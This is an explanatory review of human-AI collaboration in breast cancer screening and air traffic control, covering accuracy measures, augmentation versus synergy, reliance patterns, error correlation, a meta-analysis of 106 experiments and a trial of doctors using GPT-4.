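# Human-AI collaboration in medical diagnosis and traffic management: when the pair decides better than either alone

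## Diagnosis, traffic control and what counts as a better decision

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to a single judgment, such as whether a scan shows cancer or which of two aircraft should turn. Doctors use these systems to read scans and work up cases, and traffic controllers receive alerts, forecasts and suggested solutions from them. People usually hope that the person and the machine will catch each other's mistakes. Researchers test this by comparing the joint decisions with those that each would have reached alone, which requires an agreed measure of a better decision. The measure must differ between radiology departments and control rooms because the work is different.

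### Reading a mammogram

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A radiologist or other trained reader examines the images, compares them with any from earlier rounds, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most women are not recalled. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports that 2.15 million women attended screening in 2024/25 and that 19,291 cancers were found, or 9.0 per 1,000 women.

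English screening centres normally have two readers judge each mammogram, and arbitration settles any disagreement. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 women whose two readers had worked independently. At first appointments, the first reader wanted to recall 9.6% of women and the second 8.9%; after arbitration, the centres recalled 7.5%. At later appointments, where readers had earlier images to compare, the centres recalled 3.0%. The two readers disagreed on about 6% of women at first appointments. Among women who turned out to have cancer, they disagreed on about one in ten.

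A recall means only that cancer is suspected. Of the women whom the centres recalled, 11% had cancer at first appointments and 30% at later ones. A decision not to recall does not rule out cancer either. 0.2% of women developed an "interval cancer", one found before the next scheduled screen, and doctors found more cancers at that next screen. Some of these were probably visible the first time, and some had probably not yet grown.

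### Keeping aircraft apart

An en-route air traffic controller manages a sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross while climbing, cruising or descending. The controller guides each aircraft from its entry point to its exit point, keeping it at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically from every other aircraft. A *conflict* is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than this.

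SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, a page in an online aviation safety reference, works through a typical case. Two aircraft are on crossing paths. If their speeds were equal, one would pass an ample 20 nautical miles behind the other, but it is 60 knots faster and gains a nautical mile every minute. After 15 minutes the gap is down to 5 nautical miles, and it keeps shrinking past the crossing point. The controller has to notice this while the aircraft are still far apart, and then act. Software helps with the arithmetic. Short-term conflict alert gives up to 2 minutes' warning, according to FlightGlobal, and medium-term conflict detection identifies conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead.

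A controller has many options for each aircraft. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control (2026)* notes that controllers usually assign headings in steps of 5 degrees and can choose among about 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes 72 headings and over 1,400 combinations of heading and level for a single aircraft, without counting changes in speed. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, use the term "solution space" for the actions that are safe and also respect the operational constraints. In 2024 the control centre at Maastricht introduced a display that shows the limits of this space and leaves the choice within them to the controller.

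The research also covers two related jobs. One is air traffic flow management, which takes place hours earlier. A network manager compares the number of flights planned through a sector with the number it can handle, then delays flights on the ground, reroutes them or redraws the sectors, as Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming*. The other is in road control rooms, where operators watch cameras and sensor data for crashes, stopped vehicles and queues, and respond by setting speed limits, closing lanes or calling the emergency services.

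### What the two fields have in common, and where they part

Radiologists and air traffic controllers both look for rare, dangerous events among many ordinary ones, using judgment that takes years to acquire. Both are also responsible for the outcome. Pham, Ali and colleagues stress in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that, under current arrangements, controllers may accept or reject a tool's suggestions and still make the final decision. Doctors who consult a diagnostic AI likewise remain responsible for the diagnosis.

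The most obvious difference between diagnosis and air traffic control is the time available to decide. A mammogram can wait for a second reader and, if necessary, an arbitrator, and a difficult diagnosis may take days. A controller who receives a short-term alert has seconds to decide while other aircraft still need attention.

The two jobs also differ in what counts as a right answer. A patient either has cancer or does not, so two readers who disagree cannot both be right. Two air traffic controllers, however, can resolve the same conflict differently and both do it well. Pham and colleagues note that controllers develop their own preferences over time; one may habitually change an aircraft's altitude where a colleague would change its course. In air traffic control, how often a person and an AI agree is therefore a poor measure of the quality of either.

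It is also harder to find out who was right in traffic control than in screening. Researchers can usually check screening decisions against what later happened to the patient, though sometimes only after years. When a controller resolves a conflict, nobody can be sure that it would have happened, especially since controllers tend to step in early. *AirTrafficGen (2025)*, a method for generating simulated traffic, treats two aircraft at overlapping levels as clear of each other only if they will stay 20 nautical miles apart, four times the usual minimum. A day without collisions doesn't prove good control either. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks (2025)* notes that any breach of the separation minimum counts as an incident, and that international rules also call for controllers to keep traffic moving in good order. Researchers therefore rely on simulators,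 where they can replay the same traffic with and without a tool and count losses of separation, delays and extra miles.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether to recall a woman, researchers use two measures of accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that the reader flags. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not flag. What these measures mean in practice depends on the *base rate*, the share of all women examined who have cancer.

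Lee, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, report a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2% for US screening with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. About 6.6 examinations per 1,000 in their data involved a cancer. Applied to 10,000 women, those rates give the following:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
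| Recalled | 58 | 775 | 833 |
| Not recalled | 8 | 9,159 | 9,167 |
| Total | 66 | 9,934 | 10,000 |

The radiologists find 58 of 66 cancers, but only one in 14 of the women they recall has the disease. Because so few women have cancer, even a small error rate among the healthy ones produces many false alarms. If one in ten patients had cancer, and the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, more than half of those they flagged would have it. The table also shows why the percentage of correct answers is a poor guide here. The radiologists are right 92.2% of the time, but someone who recalled nobody would be right 99.3% of the time and would miss every cancer.

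Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how well the reader can tell cancer from its absence and how much suspicion the reader requires before recalling someone. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, separated these factors by asking 21 Dutch radiologists to give each mammogram a suspicion score from −100 to 100 alongside the usual verdict. They followed up 40,829 of these readings. The area under the curve (AUC) calculated from the scores was 0.91, which means roughly that a random mammogram with cancer scores higher than a random one without it 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

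Moving the radiologists' threshold for recall changes the balance between missed cancers and false alarms but not the AUC. The Dutch readers flagged 2.26% of mammograms. By the study's estimate, flagging ten more per 1,000 would find 0.29 more cancers, or one for every 34 more flags, while flagging ten fewer would miss 0.65 more. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the Dutch threshold is about right for the Netherlands. Two American studies that they cite put the best recall rate at 7–9% and 12–14%, so the best rate varies with the screening programme and with how its organisers weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm.

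If radiologists find more cancers with an AI's help, they may have become better at recognising cancer, or the AI may have made them more willing to recall patients, which they could have done without it. Researchers cannot tell which from sensitivity alone. They also need to report specificity, or decide before the trial how many extra false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer.

The AI has a threshold too. Many mammography systems produce a risk score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off that turns it into a decision. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested cut-offs that flagged 10%, 3%, 2% and 1% of examinations. The same software flags ten times as many examinations at the first cut-off as at the last, so a figure for "the accuracy of the AI alone" means little unless the cut-off is known.

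### Augmentation, synergy and the three-arm test

"Better with AI" can mean two things. *Augmentation* means that the joint decision is more accurate than the person's alone. *Synergy* means that it is more accurate than both the person's alone and the AI's alone; many papers call this complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the definition in terms of errors. If *L* stands for the average error over a given set of cases, synergy requires

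*L*(pair) < min { *L*(person), *L*(AI) },

while augmentation requires only *L*(pair) < *L*(person).

Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, discussed in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), show that an AI can make people much more accurate without the pair doing better than the AI alone. Both experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. This is a large augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was more accurate than the pair. When people had to classify images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

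To see the difference, an experiment needs three arms: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, all tested on comparable cases. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, observe that much of the work showing that people do better with AI never checks whether the pair also beats the AI alone. Without the AI-alone arm, the hotel experiment would have shown only a gain of 14 points. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed only experiments with all three arms and found that, on average, there was augmentation but no synergy. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how effective their existing systems are, and those that skip the three-way test are likely to do so.

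The missing arm is sometimes excusable. Where law or caution forbids an AI to decide by itself, a hospital may only want to know whether its doctors do better with the software than without it, and measuring augmentation is enough for that. Some tasks also can't be done by the person alone or by the AI alone, so a study can't include that arm.

The "person alone" arm of a trial needs to be chosen as carefully as the AI arm. Radiologists vary more in false alarms than in missed cancers. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures* for 2011 to 2021, 94.3% of US radiologists reached the acceptable range for sensitivity with tomosynthesis, but only 72.1% did for specificity. Outperforming a weak reader is therefore little evidence of a pair's value. In a country with double reading, the relevant comparison is with two readers and an arbitrator, so a trial that compares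 one radiologist with AI to one without it doesn't show whether the pair would improve on current practice.

Even a well-run test has limits. Synergy is relative, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, and a poor reader and a poor AI can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. It can also be measured only in hindsight, over a set of cases whose true answers are known, and gives no direct guidance on whether to trust the reader or the AI about a new mammogram. Testing is even harder in air traffic control, where an "AI alone" arm with live aircraft is hardly conceivable, so all three arms should be run in a simulator.

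### Four ways of pairing a person with an AI

So far "the pair" has been a single thing, but a person and an AI can share a decision in quite different ways.

The most studied arrangement by far is *AI as advisor*, in which the AI recommends and a person makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed worked this way. Tools that propose a new heading to a controller, who may accept or reject it, also work this way. Such a proposal is called an *advisory*.

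A person and an AI can also make *separate judgments*, which a rule or a meeting then combines. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a version of this. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI scored it independently. A case went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist had marked it as suspicious or the AI had given it a risk score of 10. The radiologists saw the AI's results only at the meeting, so those results could not affect their first reading.

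In a *division of cases*, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person, a rule known as *deferral*. For instance, an AI might clear the mammograms with the lowest risk scores and leave the rest to radiologists. Nobody gives a second opinion on the cases the AI keeps, so the results depend heavily on which cases it passes on.

Finally, in *AI acting under supervision*, the system carries out actions itself while a person watches and can intervene. Pham and colleagues imagine a control room where this depends partly on the controller's preference. One controller takes only suggestions from the AI, while another lets it resolve certain conflicts by itself under set conditions.

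## When a pair can be more accurate than its better member

If a radiologist and an AI give the same answer about a scan, comparing their answers gives no reason to change it, even if it is wrong. The pair can therefore usually be more accurate than its better member only by correctly deciding more of the cases where they disagree than that member would alone.

### Eight possible outcomes

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question alone, then sees an AI's answer, then makes a final decision. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, so every case falls into one of eight patterns. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call these "reliance patterns" and write each as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order person, AI, final decision. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and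 the person kept their answer. The table gives the counts for two of their medical datasets.

| Pattern | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
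| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

This tally only works for questions with one right answer, so in air traffic control it suits predicting conflicts much better than choosing how to resolve them.

### Human correction and algorithmic correction

If a pair always keeps an answer that both parties gave, patterns 110 and 001 do not occur. The pair's accuracy can then differ from the AI's only because of cases where the two parties disagree and the final decision follows the person. In those cases, the pair gains on the AI when the person was right (101) and loses when the AI was right (010). The pair is therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when 101 is more common than 010, that is, when the person is right in more than half of these cases. Campagner and colleagues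 call this condition *human correction*.

Similarly, the pair beats the person exactly when 011 is more common than 100. This condition is called *algorithmic correction*, and it means that when the person and the AI disagree and the final decision follows the AI, the AI is right more often than not. If a pair keeps every answer the person and the AI agree on, it achieves synergy exactly when it has both kinds of correction. If one party is known to be stronger, it is enough to check that the pair beats that party, because it then also beats the weaker one. When the AI is stronger, this means checking for human correction.

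In practice people do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shared. The general condition, Theorem 4 in the paper, allows for this. Synergy occurs if and only if

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001) and

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001),

where P is the share of all cases that show a pattern. The right-hand side is the net cost of departing from shared answers: how often the final decision throws away a right answer that both parties gave, minus how often it replaces a wrong one. The net benefit of each kind of correction has to exceed that cost. If departures from shared answers do more good than harm, the cost is negative and can make up for a small shortfall in correction.

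All of this follows by subtraction from the definition of synergy, so it assumes nothing about how the doctor thinks or how the AI works, and no experiment could refute it. It is useful because it shows where a particular pair gains and loses.

### Knee scans and colon lesions

The knee MRI data come from 12 radiologists who classified scans with advice from a simulated AI. Alone, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. The pair reached 77%, slightly better than the radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone.

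Algorithmic correction held because the final decision replaced a wrong human answer with a correct AI one in 46 cases, and a correct human answer with a wrong AI one in only 21. Human correction failed because the final decision kept 202 correct human answers when the AI was wrong but 238 wrong ones when the AI was correct, a net loss of 36 correct decisions compared with the AI alone. Departures from answers the human and AI agreed on lost another 10, so the pair made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI would have made alone.

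The pair could have done far better. The radiologist and the AI were both wrong in only 83 of the 1,548 cases. If the radiologists had settled every disagreement correctly and left shared answers alone, the pair would have been right 94.6% of the time, 14 points above the AI. Hemmer and colleagues call this kind of room for improvement "complementarity potential", as distinct from the gain a pair actually achieves.

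The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips of lesions from real colonoscopies and judged whether each was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The AI was a real product. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 80%. When the endoscopist and the AI disagreed, siding with the endoscopist was right 954 times and wrong 251 times, and siding with the AI was right 827 times and wrong 540 times. When they agreed, changing the shared answer helped slightly. Both were wrong together more often here, so the highest accuracy the pair could reach by choosing between their answers was lower, at 87.0%. The pair achieved about a third of the possible gain over the endoscopists alone.

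The counts also show how well each group told good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, the radiologists kept their own answer 91% of the time if it was right and 84% of the time if it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished the two situations. The endoscopists kept 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones. Reverberi and colleagues found that correct advice multiplied the endoscopists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while incorrect advice divided them by 1.85. They attribute this to the endoscopists weighing their own confidence against how reliable the AI seemed on each lesion, though the AI gave no reasons for its answers.

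The endoscopists may have changed some of their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. They always viewed each clip first without the AI's diagnosis and then with it at least two weeks later, so they made their final decision on a second viewing. That would help explain why 418 final decisions were wrong when the endoscopist and the AI had both been right, or right when both had been wrong. The endoscopists could also answer "uncertain", and so, in effect, could the AI. Because the counts cover almost every reading, they probably include uncertain answers as errors. If so, the 73% figure understates how accurate the AI was when it gave a definite diagnosis.

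### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of their seven datasets: colorectal endoscopy, the grading of ulcerative colitis, and the detection of spinal fractures on X-rays. In grading ulcerative colitis, the person scored 83%, the AI 80% and the pair 84%. In detecting spinal fractures, the person scored 79%, the AI 78% and the pair 88%. In all three datasets, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed every time, though algorithmic correction held in all seven.

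The paper calls this pattern a "dominance trap". A strong AI can hinder synergy if its users don't notice when it is wrong. The paper suggests that they come to rely on the AI and intervene less.

When a person and a more accurate AI disagree, the AI is right more often. A doctor who keeps his or her own answer equally often whether it is right or wrong will therefore keep more wrong answers than right ones in these disagreements. In the knee data, the AI was right in 284 disagreements and the radiologists in 223. For the pair to be more accurate than the AI alone, the radiologists had to keep their right answers at more than 1.27 times the rate at which they kept their wrong ones. The actual ratio was 1.08.

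The suggestion that people intervened too little does not fit the counts well. In the four datasets without synergy, doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They gave up some correct answers, but their larger mistake was overruling the AI when it was right.

The trap can also be escaped. In one of the four failures, on inflammatory lesions of the small bowel, human correction fell short by only 14 cases (336 against 350), and the pair finished half a point behind the AI. Synergy also doesn't require people to take good advice most of the time. In the colitis data, doctors who were wrong rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it (345 cases against 174), but the pair still came out ahead because doctors were even more likely to reject bad advice.

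Seven datasets are not enough to show how general the trap is. Five of them used a simulated AI, and both datasets with a real one showed synergy. Campagner and colleagues say their study is not a controlled validation. The tasks and doctors differed between datasets, so the strength of the AI is only one possible reason why the results differed. Some totals are also puzzling. Seven orthopaedists judging 12 spinal X-rays should have made 84 decisions, but the paper reports 288, so the 9-point gain in that dataset deserves some caution.

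### Errors in the same places

The ceiling for a pair depends on how often both parties are wrong at once, and their separate accuracies do not determine this. The missing quantity is *error correlation*, the degree to which the person and the AI fail on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define it as the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, "the person is wrong" and "the AI is wrong". If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the error correlation, then

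P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)].

If a doctor and an AI are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), both are wrong in 4% of cases and they disagree in 32%. The pair can then be right in at most 96% of cases, which requires resolving every disagreement correctly. With an error correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases, they disagree in 16%, and the maximum drops to 88%. At a correlation of 1, they are always wrong on the same cases, so pairing them can't improve accuracy.

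For the counts above, the formula gives an error correlation of about 0.04 for knee MRI and 0.36 for colorectal endoscopy. If their errors had been unrelated, the endoscopists and their AI would both have been wrong about 660 times, but they were both wrong 1,371 times. The knee MRI pair therefore had the better starting position, yet it was the one that failed. A low error correlation gives a pair more chances to correct one member's mistakes, but the pair benefits only if it settles its disagreements correctly. The knee MRI advice also came from a simulated AI, so the figure of 0.04 is weak evidence about the errors of a real one.

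Hemmer and colleagues trace the different errors that people and AI make to differences in information and capability. A radiologist may have met the patient or read the medical record, while the AI has only the pixels of the scan. Their capabilities also differ, so they can process the same information differently. An AI may pick up tiny variations in an image, and a person can draw on a broader understanding of the world.

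Small clinical studies with real AI systems have found that radiologists and AI make mostly different errors. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* used 30 mammograms, ten of them with cancer. Most readers got six of the 30 wrong and the AI did poorly on seven, but only one mammogram was in both groups. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity* reports that only two of 197 hip fractures were missed by both the radiologist and the AI. These figures show the potential of combining the two, but counting a fracture whenever either party sees one would also include both parties' false alarms. When *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated that rule for chest X-rays, sensitivity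 rose to 90.0%, but specificity fell to 90.0%, compared with 97.0% for the AI alone.

An AI may also be a more useful partner than a second person. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and image-recognition networks label 4,800 images, many of them blurred by added noise. They estimated that the correlation in confidence across images was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. Mixed pairs were therefore often more accurate than pairs of the same kind, although a person paired with a weak network sometimes did worse than two people. The networks are now several generations old, so the 0.4 correlation may not hold for current systems.

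### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement with an AI can make a doctor too sure of a diagnosis. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient, and their judgments rest on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI is only responding to the same shadow on the same X-ray as the doctor, its flag adds nothing and the chance remains 6.5%.

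Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*, and experiments, including some with radiologists, have found people doing it. Amin and colleagues work out how much it reduces accuracy. In their model, the truth is a number to be estimated, and the person and the AI have each seen some of the many small clues to it. The *overlap*, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen.

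Three further quantities measure how precise the available information is: *τ*₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, *τ*ₚ for the person's clues and *τ*ₐ for the AI's. The person's expected squared error is 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₚ) when working alone. With the AI's advice, and with correlation neglect, it is

1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₚ + *τ*ₐ.

The first term is the error the person would make if the two sets of clues really were separate. The second is the error added by the overlap. If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues (*λ* < ½), the advice helps on average, however weak the AI is. If the person already has more than half, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and the advice helps only if *τ*ₐ exceeds (*τ*₀ + *τ*ₚ)(2*λ* − 1).

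When *τ*₀ and *τ*ₚ are 1 and *λ* is 0.7, the person alone has an expected error of 0.500. Advice from a weak AI with *τ*ₐ = 0.4 raises the error to 0.514, only because the person counts the overlap twice. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would use the new information in the advice to reduce the error to 0.489.

A stronger AI, with *τ*ₐ = 0.9, lowers the error of the person who double-counts to 0.495. This is synergy, because the AI alone would have an error of 0.526. But once *τ*ₐ passes about 1.06, the AI does better alone. With these settings, synergy occurs only when the AI's precision is between 80% and 106% of the person's, and there is none if the overlap exceeds 0.75.

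A better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a new version draws more clues from the same pool, the share of those clues that the person already knows stays roughly constant. That share changes when the AI gains access to a new kind of information, or when people change what they look at. The size of the overlap in a real radiology department or control room is unknown, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

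### What a rule would have to know

Someone who knew exactly how the AI's answers relate to their own and to the truth could never be worse off for seeing them. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that, without that knowledge, no general rule for combining the two answers, such as following whichever party is more confident, can guarantee this.

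Overall accuracies alone are not enough to make a pair more accurate than its better member. If a hospital knows only that the AI is right more often than the doctor, it should follow the AI in every disagreement, which makes the pair exactly as accurate as the AI. Peng and colleagues study rules that have more information. Each party states a *calibrated* probability for every case, meaning that of all the patients to whom a doctor gives a 60% chance of illness, 60% are ill. The rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Even with this information, any fixed rule that does not essentially always defer to the same party will, in some situations, be less accurate than the *worse* of the two.

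The following example, built in the same way as their proof, shows how this can happen. It has 64 patients, six of them ill.

| Patients | True state | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Verdict of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ill | 60% | 10% | healthy |
| 3 | ill | 10% | 60% | healthy |
| 2 | healthy | 60% | 0% | healthy |
| 2 | healthy | 0% | 60% | healthy |
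| 27 | healthy | 10% | 0% | healthy |
| 27 | healthy | 0% | 10% | healthy |

The doctor's probabilities are calibrated. Three of the five patients at 60% are ill, three of the 30 at 10%, and none of those at 0%. The same is true of the AI. If each party calls a patient ill when the probability is above 50%, each makes five errors, missing three ill patients and raising two false alarms. Following the more confident party makes six errors, because a 10% probability expresses more confidence in health than a 60% probability does in illness. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same six errors.

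The problem is visible only when the columns of the table are read together. Every patient with one probability of 60% and one of 10% is ill. A hospital that had recorded both parties' answers alongside the eventual diagnoses could learn this and get all 64 patients right. Statisticians call this information the *joint distribution* of the two predictions and the outcome. Calibration can't replace it, because a probability that is correct on average can be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees.

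Under the theorem, a rule can safely let one calibrated party overrule the other only when that party is completely certain, at 0% or 100%, because it is then always right. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. The theorem applies only to fixed rules for answering yes-or-no questions, scored by the number of right answers. Under squared error, simply averaging the two probabilities is never worse than the worse party. And a doctor who disagrees with an AI doesn't have to follow a fixed rule, but can look at the scan again and use details that neither probability captures.

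*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person who knows only that an AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative can be sure to do better with the AI than without it, which is augmentation rather than synergy. The person can compare the AI's prediction with the one they would have expected from their own judgment, then move their estimate slightly in the direction of the difference. If the two parties' errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when the other is too low, this adjustment reliably improves the estimate. If the errors are positively correlated, improvement is guaranteed only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's own judgment noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error.

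Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Changing the prompt often lowered the correlation but made it negative in only one of 12 attempts. In that attempt, the researchers asked the model for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. This made the model's own predictions less accurate, but combining them with the human predictions gave a slightly smaller error than before.

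## Average results, and what happens when the AI is the stronger party

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation but no synergy on average. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone.

### Pooling 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for research published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They kept the 74 that described an original experiment testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, in enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. Many experiments had several conditions or performance measures, so the analysis contains 370 results.

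One experiment might count correct answers while another rates the quality of a text. To compare them, the researchers converted every result into *Hedges' g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means that the pairs scored about 5 points higher. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

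The pairs did clearly better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. They did slightly worse than whichever party had done better alone in the same experiment, with an average of −0.23. Leaving out each paper in turn kept this second average between −0.28 and −0.19, so it does not depend on any one paper.

The average hides a sharp split, as the table shows. All its figures compare the pairs with their better member.

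| Experiments | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When people were stronger than the AI, the pair did better than either alone. When the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Those pairs still beat people alone by 0.74, which put them a little over halfway between the people's level and the AI's.

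Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Their analysis doesn't test this, but the idea fits the experiments with hotel reviews and birds, and it resembles the dominance trap in the medical datasets. A stronger AI is also harder for the pair to outperform, as with the knee scans.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when deciding whether to recall a woman after a mammogram or predicting whether two aircraft will come into conflict. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

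### What the averages leave open

The results varied widely. Chance differences between samples don't explain about 98% of the variation, and the two splits explain only part of that 98%. The average is therefore a poor forecast of how any particular pair will perform.

The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* observed that researchers tend to pick tasks that AI does well. If the AI is stronger in about seven experiments out of ten, averaging the AI-stronger and human-stronger figures across all the experiments gives −0.23. With a different mix of tasks, the same pairs could have shown no loss. The split by strength is therefore more informative than the overall figure.

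The same referee pointed out that hospitals keep people involved partly to prevent rare, disastrous errors, which barely affect average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending measures that give more weight to errors with worse consequences, but their meta-analysis couldn't solve the problem because it could only pool what the experiments had recorded. Another referee doubted that outperforming the person alone counted as any kind of synergy, since a search engine or a word processor can also improve someone's work. The researchers therefore adopted the word "augmentation".

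Most of the experiments also predate today's leading language models, and many used simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people recruited online for small payments, though Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. Some experiments measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15. Nearly all of the experiments used AI as an advisor, so they provide little evidence about other arrangements. Only three assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to establish whether that works better.

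Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, probably doesn't explain the lack of synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in the synergy results, and it would normally make synergy look larger. They did find signs of it in the comparison of human-AI pairs with people alone, so the true augmentation may be smaller than 0.64.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Language models have made it common in medicine for the AI to be the stronger party. In the best-known trial, from late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half of them, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have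 seen them in training.

For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group an answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

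The 92% should be read with caution because it comes from three runs on six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers, which a model produces in seconds, while the doctors were working against the clock. The doctors with GPT-4 never saw the answers that scored 92%. They had an ordinary chat window and could ask it anything, and nine of the 25 had used such a chatbot at most once before. The trial therefore measured what doctors gained from access to the model, not how well they would have corrected its finished answers.

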